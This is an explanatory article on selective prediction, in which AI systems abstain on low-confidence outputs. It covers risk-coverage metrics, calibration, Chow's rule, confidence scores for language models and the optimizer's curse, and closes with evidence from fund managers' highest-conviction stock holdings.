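# Can restricting AI systems to their most confident outputs make them reliable?

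## Confidence, coverage and abstention

Selective classification, or selective prediction, is a way to get dependable answers from an AI system that makes too many mistakes. The system answers only the cases it is most confident about and abstains on the rest, which go to a person or a stronger system, or remain unanswered. The idea dates from the 1950s, when engineers were designing machines to read the characters printed on cheques. Interest in it has revived with large language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right.

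A system that is wrong on 30% of cases may still be right on nearly all of the cases where its confidence is highest, and anyone who could pick those out would have a reliable tool without building a better one. In finance, healthcare and law, a mistake is often far worse than a referral. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that it is reasonable in such settings to let a language model abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong. Rabanser (2025) gives the example in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* of a diagnostic model that cannot confidently classify a tumour as malignant or benign and flags the scan for a radiologist, so that the specialist's time goes to the hard cases.

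Restricting a system to its most confident outputs makes it more reliable only if its confidence tends to be higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones. A system can be most confident where it is mistaken. The ranking also has to hold under distribution shift, when the cases met in use differ from those used to train the system or set its confidence threshold.

### Ten ranked outputs

A selective classifier consists of a predictor that produces an answer for each case, a confidence score for that answer, and a threshold. The system gives its answer if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this definition, under which the score can be any number, not necessarily a probability, because it is used only to rank the outputs.

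Coverage is the share of cases on which the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate on those cases, so it excludes mistakes the system would have made on the cases it withheld. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold changes.

Suppose a system has produced ten outputs, seven right and three wrong. When they are sorted from highest to lowest confidence, the wrong ones are fourth, eighth and tenth. Lowering the confidence threshold to accept one more output at a time gives the following results.

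| Outputs answered | Last one added | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

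If the system answers all ten cases, it has its ordinary error rate of 30%. Stopping after seven lowers the rate to 14% but withholds three cases, one of which the system had right. The error rate jumps from zero to 25% at the fourth output, a wrong answer with a score as high as those of right ones, then falls as the next three right answers are added. Only the top three are free of errors, and even that is weak evidence that the scores identify right answers, because a random ordering of these ten outputs would put three right ones on top 29% of the time.

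### Two ways to grade a ranking

Researchers usually summarize the whole ordering with a single number, such as the AUROC, which is the chance that a random right output scores above a random wrong one. Seven right and three wrong outputs make 21 right-wrong pairs. Three right outputs rank above the error in fourth place, six above the one in eighth, and all seven above the one at the bottom. So 16 of the 21 pairs are in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Guessing would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

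The other common measure is the AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, for which lower is better. On a finite set it is the average of the selective risks in the last column of the table, which is how Luo and colleagues compute it, and here it is 0.153. Even a ranking that put all three errors last would have an AURC of 0.065, because at full coverage the system has to answer the cases it gets wrong. Subtracting this minimum leaves an excess AURC (E-AURC) of 0.088, which is the part that a better ranking could remove. A random ranking would average 0.30. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, grades scores on a scale from random to perfect ranking. On that scale, the ranking of the ten outputs is about 62% of the way to perfect.

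AUROC and AURC can disagree, which matters to anyone who plans to use only the most confident outputs. For example, a ranking of ten outputs with errors in first, ninth and tenth place has the same AUROC, 0.67, as one with errors in fifth, seventh and eighth place, because both put the correct output above the wrong one in 14 of the 21 possible pairs. But the AURC, where lower is better, is 0.324 for the first ranking and 0.166 for the second. The first ranking does worse than random shuffling would on average, because the answered set includes the top error at every threshold. In a list of ten, an error in first place adds about 29 times as much to the AURC as an error in last place. Rabanser and Papernot warn more generally that a higher AUROC does not guarantee higher accuracy on the answered cases.

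AURC also has a weakness because it averages risk over coverages a user may never choose. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the expected risk when the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random, but people don't choose coverage that way. A user who will act only on the most confident fifth of outputs should look at the low-coverage end of the curve.

### Calibration and ranking

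A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the outputs it marks 80% are correct. Calibration is different from ranking outputs well by confidence.

Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. A system that assigns 70% confidence to every output and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a confidence threshold can't separate its right outputs from its wrong ones, because any threshold keeps either all of them or none. Another system might assign 99% to all its right outputs and 98% to all its wrong ones. The 98% is badly miscalibrated, since none of those outputs is right, but a threshold between the two figures keeps every right output and drops every wrong one.

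Calibration lets people set a threshold according to the error rate they will accept. If the scores are calibrated, a cut-off of 0.8 keeps the error rate among the answers to 20% or less, and nobody has to check past answers to know that. With uncalibrated scores, someone needs a set of cases with known answers to place the cut-off. This is presumably why people so often try calibration first when they want a system to abstain well. However, many standard calibration methods only rescale the scores. Temperature scaling, for instance, divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot show that such rescaling rarely changes the order of the outputs, so it does little to improve the choice of which outputs to keep.

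### Chow's rule

In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a character-reading machine should answer and when it should abstain. Chow's rule is to answer only when the chance of error is below the penalty for abstaining divided by the penalty for an error. Chow returned to the problem in 1970, and *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both papers.

Suppose a right answer carries no penalty and abstaining carries a fixed one. The expected penalty for answering is then the chance of error times the penalty for an error, and the system should answer only when this is smaller than the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only if its chance of being right is above 80%. (If right answers also carry a penalty, this ratio is calculated after subtracting that penalty from the other two.) *Classification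 with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figures to point out that the system needs to know only whether its chance of being right is above 80%, not the exact probability. It would answer at both 88% and 96%.

How many of the ten outputs the system should give depends on how bad an abstention is compared with an error. If an abstention counts as 0.2 of an error, giving only the top three outputs is equivalent to 1.4 errors (seven abstentions), while giving the top seven is equivalent to 1.6 (one error and three abstentions). If an abstention counts as 0.3 of an error, the totals become 2.1 and 1.9, so the system should give seven, even though the ranking and its accuracy haven't changed.

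Chow's 1970 paper, also in Agrawala's volume, shows that the threshold caps the error rate. If the system answers only cases whose chance of error is at most 20%, then at most 20% of its answers will be wrong on average. The paper also shows that abstention seldom removes one error for each answer withheld, because some of those answers would have been right. In one example, a machine sorts items into two equally common classes by a single measurement, and three-eighths of all items fall in a range where the classes overlap and one is twice as likely as the other. If the machine always picks the likelier class in that range, it is wrong on 12.5% of all items. To eliminate those errors, it must withhold answers for the entire range, including the two-thirds it would have got right.

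All of this assumes that the true chance of error is known. Chow conceded in 1957 that realistic estimates of the noise in printed characters were not easy to get. The chance of error is even harder to estimate for language models, including when they answer "I don't know", because the range of possible questions is much wider than the range of smudged digits. Only scores that serve as a proxy for the true chance are available for these models.

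### Where a language model's score comes from

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 methods of producing such a score. Eleven need only the text the model generates. The other 16 need access to the model's internal states, so they work only with open models.

Token probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence score. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability, and averaging these over the answer yields a score. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean. The result depends on how predictable the wording is, as well as on whether the answer is right. A variant in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) partly avoids this problem by asking the same model whether its answer is correct and using the probability it gives to the word "True"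 as the score.

Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) does this in two ways, asking for the number either straight away or after step-by-step reasoning. This works with any chatbot, but the number can be nearly worthless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Like the system that marked everything 70%, such a score does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Luo and colleagues try to improve the stated percentage through training that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, with larger rewards and penalties for answers higher in the ranking.

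Confidence can also be measured by agreement among repeated samples, which doesn't require the model to assess itself. The user asks the model the same question, say, 20 times and uses the share of matching answers as the score. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing before measuring how spread out they are. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that semantic entropy detects made-up answers better than raw token probabilities do. Both methods require running the model many times for one answer, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will still appear certain.

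A probe is a classifier that learns which patterns in a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while answering, go with right answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 for simple linear probes on questions where the small models' stated confidence was close to chance. So the models contained some usable information about their own errors that their stated percentages did not reflect. But an AUROC in that range is middling at best, and the ten-output ranking with its error in fourth place also falls in that range.

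Finally, a second model, called a verifier, can score the first model's output. The verifier may need only the text, so it too can work with closed models.

### What "recovering reliability" can mean

The claim that abstention makes an unreliable system reliable can mean any of three things. The weakest is that the answers given have a lower error rate than the system's outputs overall. In the ten-output example, the drop from 30% to 14% satisfies this claim, and any score with an AUROC above 0.5 will reduce the error rate at some threshold.

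A more demanding claim is that the error rate falls below a fixed target. Halving the error rate may be a welcome improvement but still leave it far too high for the job. If the target is 10%, the system can answer only three of the ten cases, because answering seven would exceed the target.

In practice, the most important claim is that the system meets the target at useful coverage, because a system can often meet a strict target by answering almost nothing. The system in the example does not do this. When it answers at least half of the cases, its selective risk never drops below 14%, whereas a perfect ranking of the same ten outputs would let it answer seven with no errors.

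*AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) describes two ways to pose the problem. One can cap the risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk. What counts as useful coverage depends on who takes the withheld cases and how the burden of handling them compares with the harm of an error, which is the ratio in Chow's rule. A radiology department with spare specialists can accept 30% coverage, but a service that has nobody to refer cases to probably can't. An AUROC or AURC alone isn't enough for either of them to judge a system, because neither metric gives the error rate at the coverage they need.

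## How much a confidence ranking can reduce errors in theory

A confidence score ranks outputs that a system has already produced but cannot correct them. The number of right outputs therefore limits how far withholding low-confidence outputs can cut the error rate. Within that limit, the reduction depends on how much the scores of right and wrong outputs overlap, especially at the top of the ranking.

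### The limit for a perfect ranking

If a system is right on 70% of cases, a perfect ranking puts all its right outputs above all its wrong ones, so the system can answer up to 70% of cases without an error. Any further answers are wrong. At 80% coverage, 70 of every 80 answers are right, an error rate of 12.5%, and at full coverage the error rate is 30%. In general, if a is the overall accuracy and c is the coverage, the highest possible selective accuracy is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. Rabanser reports an experiment that matches this limit exactly, so the limit is attainable in principle.

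The proof is a counting argument. The number of correct answers a system gives cannot exceed the number of correct outputs it has, or the total number of answers it gives. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a feasibility test. A system that must be right on 90% of its answers at 50% coverage needs an overall accuracy of at least 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. If its accuracy is lower, recalibration or a better confidence score cannot meet the target, because the system has too few correct outputs to select from. The remaining options are to improve the predictor, relax the target or accept a looser definition of success.

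Jiang and colleagues apply the test to the diagnosis of ultra-rare diseases from a patient's recorded findings. Eight language models small enough for a hospital to run itself named the right disease first in at most 4.6% of these cases. If a model answered only the tenth of cases it was most confident about, even a perfect ranking would make it right on at most 46% of them, so none of the eight could reach a 50% target. When the right disease only has to appear among the top five suggestions, the same target rules out only four of the models.

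Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Exomiser, a diagnostic tool that clinicians already use, ranked the right gene first in 13.3% of the ultra-rare cases when it had only the patient's findings to go on. A perfect confidence ranking could therefore make the most confident 10% of its answers all correct. When confidence was measured by the gap between the tool's top two candidates, 29% of those answers were correct, which is more than double the tool's overall accuracy but far below the possible 100%.

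### From AUROC to an error rate

If a system is right 70% of the time, a perfect confidence ranking would leave no errors at 20% coverage. The actual error rate at that coverage depends on how well the ranking separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this separation, but converting an AUROC into an error rate requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

A common choice is two bell curves with the same spread, one for the scores of wrong outputs and one, centred higher, for those of correct outputs. AUROC is the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one. The difference between their scores also follows a bell curve, whose average is the distance between the two centres and whose standard deviation is √2 times that of either group. The distance, in standard deviations of either group, is therefore √2 times z, according to the formula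 in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018), where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share of the area equal to the AUROC to its left. For an AUROC of 0.75, z is 0.674, so the centres are 0.954 standard deviations apart. For 0.90, z is 1.282 and the distance is 1.812.

Suppose the system has produced 1,000 outputs, 700 right and 300 wrong, and gives only the 200 with the highest confidence scores. With an AUROC of 0.75, the threshold is 1.59 standard deviations above the centre of the wrong scores and 0.64 above the centre of the right ones. On a bell curve, about 5.6% of scores lie more than 1.59 standard deviations above the centre, and about 26.2% lie more than 0.64 above it. So the system gives about 17 wrong answers (5.6% of 300) and 183 right ones (26.2% of 700), for an error rate of about 8%.

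With an AUROC of 0.90, the threshold moves up to 2.39, which is 0.58 above the centre of the scores for right outputs. It lets through 0.85% of the wrong outputs and 28.2% of the right ones. That gives between two and three errors among 200 answers, an error rate of about 1.3%. The same steps at other coverages give the following error rates.

| Coverage | AUROC 0.75 | AUROC 0.90 | Perfect ranking |
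|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 19.7% | 11.5% | 0% |
| 50% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0% |

Even the weaker ranking cuts the error rate by nearly three-quarters at 20% coverage. Whether that makes the system reliable depends on the target error rate. For a target of 1%, right answers must outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. The ratio before filtering is 7 to 3, so the threshold must let through right answers at about 42 times the rate of wrong ones (99 divided by 7/3).

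With an AUROC of 0.90, that happens at a threshold of about 2.54, which passes 23.2% of the right outputs and 0.55% of the wrong ones. Coverage is then 0.7 × 23.2% plus 0.3 × 0.55%, or about 16%. With an AUROC of 0.75, the threshold must rise to 4.16, which passes only 0.066% of the right outputs and 0.0016% of the wrong ones. Coverage drops to about 0.05%, or one case in roughly 2,100, so someone with 1,000 cases would most likely get no answers.

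A milder requirement, such as the 80% chance of being right in the earlier example of Chow's rule, keeps more outputs. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) gives a formula for the chance of being right at each score under the equal-spread model. For the weaker ranking, the chance reaches 80% at a score of 1.04, which gives 37% coverage and an error rate of 12%. For the stronger ranking, it reaches 80% at 1.20, which gives 54% coverage and an error rate of 6%.

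### Confident errors

These figures are probably optimistic at low coverage. If the scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves with the same spread, the proportion of wrong outputs falls toward zero as the score rises, so any target error rate can be reached by lowering coverage enough. Real scores may not behave this way, and a few hundred test cases can't show what happens four standard deviations from the mean.

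Gneiting and Vogel prove that the chance of being right rises steadily with the score only if the ROC curve, the curve whose area is the AUROC, never bends upwards. If the scores of right and wrong answers are both bell-shaped, this requires them to have equal spreads. Suppose the AUROC is still 0.90 and the accuracy still 70%, but the wrong answers' scores spread 1.5 times as widely as the right ones', as they might if some mistakes got very low scores and others very high ones. The error rate at 20% coverage is then 3.9% instead of 1.3%. As the threshold gets stricter, the error rate falls to a minimum of about 3.4% and then rises again, reaching 6% at a coverage of one case in a thousand.

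Even a small group of confident errors can limit how far a threshold lowers the error rate. Suppose that 30 of the 300 wrong outputs have scores that follow the same distribution as those of the 700 right ones, while the other 270 score lower than all of these. A threshold can remove the 270, but one that keeps half of the right outputs will also keep about half of the 30, and one that keeps a tenth will keep about a tenth. The expected error rate among the answers is therefore never below 30/730, or about 4%, however few cases the system answers.

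This ranking has an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the bell-curve example, because nine-tenths of the wrong outputs rank below every right one and the rest rank below any given right one half the time. At 50% coverage its error rate is lower than the bell-curve example's, 4.1% against 5.3%, but at 20% coverage it is higher, 4.1% against 1.3%. Someone who chose between the two systems by AUROC and then used only the most confident fifth of outputs would have picked the one with the higher error rate. To lower the 4.1% floor to 1%, the number of confident errors would have to fall from 30 to about seven.

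The general principle is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics that Heng and Soh (2025) apply to abstention in *Know When to Abstain*. The best possible ranking sorts cases by a likelihood ratio, which is how common a case of that kind is among the system's right outputs divided by how common it is among its wrong ones. The ratio's highest value determines the lowest possible error rate. For equal-spread bell curves, the ratio has no maximum. With the 30 confident errors, its maximum is 10, because the top group contains all of the right outputs and a tenth of the wrong ones. A 1% error target requires a ratio of about 42.

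### Five causes of the gap

At any coverage, a real system's selective accuracy falls short of the perfect-ranking limit. In the bell-curve example with an AUROC of 0.75, this gap is 8.4 percentage points at 20% coverage. The average gap over all coverages is called the E-AURC. Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five causes: label noise, the limits of the model, ranking error, finite samples, and practical problems such as imperfect optimization and distribution shift.

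Nobody can remove label noise without changing the data. Some photographs are so blurred that people disagree about what they show, and some patients with identical records have different diseases. The perfect-ranking limit does not account for this noise. If every one of a system's outputs had the same 70% chance of being right, and nothing in the input hinted at which ones were, the limit would still allow error-free answers up to 70% coverage, but no score computed from the input could bring the expected error rate below 30%.

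A model too simple for its task also makes mistakes that a better one would avoid, and some of these end up among the accepted outputs. To reduce such mistakes, Rabanser and Papernot recommend using a larger model or training the model to imitate a stronger one. For label noise, they suggest collecting several labels per case.

Ranking error is the only one of the five that concerns the confidence score itself. At 20% coverage, it is the expected accuracy lost by selecting the 20% of cases with the highest confidence scores instead of the 20% that the model is actually most likely to get right.

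Engineers estimate both the threshold and the error rate from a limited number of test cases, so both estimates are uncertain. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many. Training may also stop before the model fits its data as well as it could, and the cases in use may differ from those in training. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap widened as this difference grew.

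They present the causes as terms in an inequality and state a theorem that the gap can never exceed the sum of these terms. This is false under the definitions they give. A counterexample is a task in which every case, whatever the input, has a 40% chance of carrying the label 1 and otherwise carries the label 0, with a model that always predicts 1. The model is right 40% of the time at any coverage, but the perfect-ranking limit is 100% up to 40% coverage, so the gap there is 0.6.

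The label-noise term is 0.4, the error rate of the best possible predictor, which would always predict 0 and be wrong 40% of the time. The ranking term is zero because the model is equally likely to be right on every case. The model term compares the chance that the model is right with the chance that the label is 1. Both are 0.4, so this term is also zero, even though the model always makes the worse of the two possible predictions. With unlimited data, the terms sum to 0.4, but the gap is 0.6. The missing 0.2 is the accuracy the model loses by not predicting 0.

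The five causes are still a useful checklist for an engineer whose system abstains badly. But the engineer can't measure each one, add them up and treat the total as an upper limit on the gap. The causes also interact, as Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge. For example, a larger model often makes fewer mistakes and ranks its outputs better.

### Why recalibration rarely helps

Recalibration takes little work because it only adjusts a finished model's scores, but it cannot reduce errors among a fixed share of answered cases if it keeps the outputs in the same order. For example, squaring the scores turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.8 into 0.64, so the first output still ranks above the second. If the system answers the top 20% of cases, it answers the same cases as before and makes the same errors.

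Squaring confidence scores between 0 and 1 doesn't change their ranking, but an engineer who keeps the cut-off fixed can easily miss this. With a cut-off of 0.7, squaring drops an output that scored 0.8, because its new score is 0.64. Coverage falls, and the error rate may fall too, but the system is still on the same risk-coverage curve and could have reached the same point by raising the original cut-off.

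Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in a range with a single value, which creates ties. If the threshold falls among the tied outputs, the system has to choose between them at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against the method for that reason.

Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant (the temperature), is a more complicated case. With two possible answers this cannot reorder cases, because confidence then depends only on the difference between the two raw scores. With three or more it can. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs and three possible answers:

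| Input | Raw scores | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Input A has two alternative answers that are moderately less likely than its top answer. Input B has one that is almost as likely as its top answer and one that is far less likely. A higher temperature considerably raises the probability of both of A's alternatives. B's close alternative gains little because it was already almost level with the top answer, so B overtakes A in the confidence ranking.

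Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because two inputs change places only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weaker than it seems because A and B cross at one temperature but remain swapped at higher ones, so the number of reordered pairs depends on the model and the data. Their experiments still support the practical conclusion, since temperature scaling left the gap almost unchanged.

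### What can change the ranking

Improving the ranking requires information about individual cases that the original score lacks. An ensemble gets this information from disagreement among its networks. Suppose one network is 90% confident on two images, and an engineer trains four more networks from different random starting points. If all four agree with the first network on one image but split on the other, averaging the networks' probabilities separates two images that the first network had scored the same.

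Another option is a learned correctness predictor, such as a probe of the model's internal activations. Heng and Soh instead measure a new case's distance from training examples that the model got right and from those it got wrong. A case closer to the ones it got right receives a higher score. They also combine these distances with the model's ordinary confidence, since the two scores can fail on different cases.

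Sometimes subtracting the second-highest candidate's score from the highest is enough to produce a useful confidence ranking. Exomiser's highest score alone was useless for selecting cases because so many cases tied for the top value. Accuracy on the top 10% was between 0 and 4.3%, depending on how ties were broken, compared with 29% when cases were ranked by the gap between the top two candidates. Jiang and colleagues explain that some cases raise all candidates' scores together, so a high top score is weak evidence that the leading candidate is right. Subtracting the second-highest score removes this shared increase.

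Jiang and colleagues prove that an engineer can't determine from the scores alone which one will rank a system's outputs better. A system could return exactly the same scores in two hypothetical worlds, with the size of the top score unrelated to its lead over the runner-up. In the first world, the system is right when the lead is above the median and wrong otherwise. Selecting cases by lead then gives 100% accuracy at 50% coverage, and selecting them by top score gives 50% accuracy. In the second world, the system is right when the top score is above the median and wrong otherwise, so selecting by top score gives 100% accuracy and selecting by lead gives 50%. An engineer can only find out which world the system is in by testing it on cases with known answers.

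The engineer can also use such cases to check whether the ranking can be improved. Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking is missing usable information. If no such predictor succeeds, the remaining errors probably come from label noise or the model itself, and a new confidence score won't remove them.

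### The optimizer's curse

Even when selecting the most confident outputs reduces errors, people tend to overestimate how reliable those outputs are. Suppose a score estimates each output's chance of being right, with some error. An output can rank near the top because it is likely to be right or because its score is too high, so overestimates are more common among the selected outputs than among all outputs. On average, the selected outputs are right less often than their scores suggest, even if the scores are unbiased across all outputs. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about business and policy decisions.

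In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes the estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the paper first reported. According to the 2007 correction, if the true values are one standard deviation apart, people pick the best option 73% of the time and still overestimate the value of their choice by an average of 0.54. At two standard deviations, they pick the best option 92% of the time and overestimate by 0.21.

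*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who worked on the same problem, explains that the curse means the decision maker expects too much from a choice, not that the choice is bad.

Suppose the true chance of being right averages 70% and varies between outputs with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Each output's confidence score equals its true chance plus random error with the same standard deviation. If both the true chances and the errors follow bell curves, the top fifth of outputs by score will have an average score of about 82%, but only about 76% of them will be right. Abstaining on the rest therefore cuts the error rate from 30% to about 24%, rather than the 18% that the scores imply.

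Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. Here half of the variation in the scores is noise, so the correction halves each score's distance from the 70% average, and 82% becomes 76%. This is a form of calibration, which makes the scores match the error rate. But if every score is equally noisy, the correction preserves their order, so the system answers the same cases.

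If some scores are noisier than others, the correction can change the order. For example, one output might have a score of 90% with an error of 12 points, and another a score of 82% with an error of 3 points. The correction keeps a fifth of the first score's distance from the average and four-fifths of the second's, which gives 74% and about 80%. The second output is the safer one to give despite its lower raw score, but identifying it requires an estimate of how noisy each score is, which a single confidence number doesn't provide.

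The curse also applies to engineers' choices. Someone who tries many thresholds or scoring methods on the same test cases and keeps the one with the lowest error rate selects partly for luck. If 27 methods were equally good and the test measured each with independent error, the best-looking one would appear about two standard errors better than it is. Methods tested on the same cases have correlated measurement errors, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. Engineers still need fresh cases to find out how well the chosen method works.

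## Evidence from fund managers' highest-conviction holdings

Fund managers rank their own judgements whenever they decide how much money to put into each stock. A manager with 160 stocks is unlikely to believe in all of them equally, and the size of each position is a clue to the manager's conviction, or confidence in the stock. US mutual funds have to report their holdings, so researchers can compare decades of these rankings with the stocks' later returns.

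Within a fund, the stocks that managers back most strongly have earned more on average than the rest of the portfolio. This seems to conflict with the finding that funds holding only a few stocks have generally done no better than funds holding many.

### Inferring conviction from a portfolio

In *Best Ideas*, Antón, Cohen and Polk (2021) tried to identify the stock each manager believed in most. They had no record of the managers' beliefs, so they inferred them from the funds' holdings. A fund's largest position is a poor guide, because the fund may hold a lot of a company only because it is a large part of the market. They therefore started with the overweight, which is the stock's share of the fund minus its share of the market. They multiplied this by the stock's own volatility, meaning how much its price moves for reasons unrelated to the market. A big overweight in a volatile stock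 adds a lot of risk, so a manager presumably needs a stronger belief to hold it.

The formula comes from standard portfolio theory. A manager who wants the most return for a given risk should overweight a stock in proportion to its expected alpha (return beyond what a model of market risk predicts) divided by the square of its own volatility. Turned around, this gives:

expected alpha = k × overweight × volatility²

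Here k measures how much the manager dislikes risk. Dividing both sides by volatility gives the expected alpha per unit of risk, or information ratio, which equals k × overweight × volatility. The manager's best idea is the stock with the highest information ratio. Since k is the same for every stock in a fund, it doesn't affect which stock ranks highest. The derivation assumes that stocks move together only through the market, and that each fund rises and falls about as much as the market does.

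Suppose a fund has 6% of its money in stock A, which makes up 5% of the market, and 4% in stock B, which makes up 0.5%. The overweights are 1 and 3.5 percentage points. If A's own volatility is 20% a year and B's is 40%, multiplying each overweight by volatility gives 0.2 for A and 1.4 for B, so B ranks well above A even though the fund has more money in A. Some managers may buy only certain kinds of stock, so Antón and colleagues also use a second version that measures the overweight against a market-weighted portfolio of the stocks the fund holds.

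Position size is still an imperfect measure of conviction. If a stock doubles in price while other prices stay the same, the fund's overweight in it roughly doubles too, even if the manager buys no more shares. Some of the holdings counted as best ideas may therefore be past winners that the manager simply hasn't sold.

The sample covers US domestic equity funds from 1983 to 2018, excluding index funds. Antón and colleagues focus on the quarter of funds whose top position had the highest information ratio, which leaves out funds that call themselves active but mostly copy an index. On average, the best idea made up 10.6% of a fund's assets, and 72% of best ideas were the top choice of only one manager at the time.

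### How the best ideas performed

Every quarter, Antón and colleagues formed a hypothetical portfolio with an equal amount in each manager's best idea. They measured its alpha with a six-factor model, which subtracts the return associated with exposure to the overall market and to five other patterns in stock returns: company size, value, profitability, investment and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning). The table shows the results in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

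| Holdings included | Six-factor alpha per month |
|---|---|
| Best idea only | 37 basis points |
| Top three ideas | 26 basis points |
| Top five ideas | 22 basis points |
| All holdings | 6 basis points (not significant) |

An alpha of 37 basis points a month comes to about 4.4% a year, which is large for professional stock picking. Antón and colleagues also tested each rank separately, from the best idea down to the tenth, and the estimates declined down the list. Each of the top five had an alpha significantly above zero, and ideas six to ten all did worse than any of the top five. So the ranking seems to be informative beyond the top pick. The gains did not reverse in later years. They probably would have if the funds had merely pushed up prices by buying.

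The size of the advantage depends on the adjustment for risk. Before this adjustment, Antón and colleagues found that managers' best ideas earned 21 basis points a month more than their holdings outside the top ten, a difference just short of statistical significance. Adjusting with the six-factor model raises the difference to 26 basis points, which is significant. The best ideas tended to behave like stocks of less profitable companies, for which the model predicts low returns, so part of the measured skill comes from beating a low prediction.

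Strategies that involve no stock picking can also show alpha under such models. Antón and colleagues cite the example of buying an index of large growth companies and selling an index of small ones, which appears to earn 44 basis points a month under a similar model. To guard against this, they also compared each best idea with stocks of similar size, value and momentum. The best ideas' alpha fell from 37 to 26 basis points but remained significant.

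Antón and colleagues ran a further test on hedge funds, using data they obtained long after writing their first draft. Across 1,662 hedge funds, best ideas had an alpha of 28 basis points a month, compared with about zero for all holdings together. The alpha of best ideas varied widely with fund size. It was 58 basis points a month at funds with less than $100 million in stocks and an estimated minus 68 at funds with more than $10 billion, though the second figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

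The advantage also varied with how hard the stock was to trade and with the manager's recent record. Among mutual funds, the third of best ideas that were hardest to trade had an alpha of 61 basis points a month, compared with 2 for the easiest third. Best ideas from managers with the strongest recent records had an alpha of 50 basis points a month, compared with 13 for those from managers with the weakest.

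Best ideas had a significant alpha during US economic expansions but not during recessions. This is weak evidence that the ranking fails in a downturn, because recessions made up less than a tenth of the months in the sample, too few for a precise estimate. But *On the Concentration of Mutual Fund Portfolio Holdings* (Lai and Chen, 2013) found a similar pattern in Taiwan, where more concentrated funds did better in rising markets and worse in falling ones. Lai and Chen attribute this to overconfidence in turbulent times.

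Antón and colleagues also found some evidence that the advantage during expansions has shrunk over the years. They suggest that the best managers may have left for hedge funds, and note that investment banks have sold products based on their method. Their estimates have also fallen. One early draft, also called *Best Ideas*, put the advantage at 39 to 127 basis points a month, and *Best Ideas* (2011) put it at 1 to 2.5% a quarter, or roughly 33 to 83 basis points a month. The 2021 version puts it at 2.8 to 4.5% a year, or about 23 to 37 basis points a month. Changes in the data and the risk models could account for some of the decline in the estimates.

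### Average returns and rates of being right

All of these figures are average returns, which can be high even when most of the picks are wrong. If four stocks out of ten beat the market by 5 percentage points in a month and the other six trail it by 2.7, the ten together beat it by an average of 0.38 points, about the same as the alpha of the best ideas.

By a rough calculation, a typical best idea might beat its benchmark in about 51% of months and 55% of years. This assumes that returns follow a bell curve and that the stock has a monthly alpha of 37 basis points. The volatility comes from a theoretical example by Antón and colleagues, in which a best idea has a total volatility of 40% a year and a volatility unrelated to the market of about 37% a year. The latter is nearly 11% a month, almost 30 times the monthly alpha. The stock could beat its benchmark less often than this, because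 stock returns are lopsided and a few huge winners pull up the average.

The best-ideas portfolio could still do well because it combined picks from many managers, which cancelled out much of the luck and left the small average advantage. An investor who bought one manager's best idea would have had little more than an even chance of beating the market that month.

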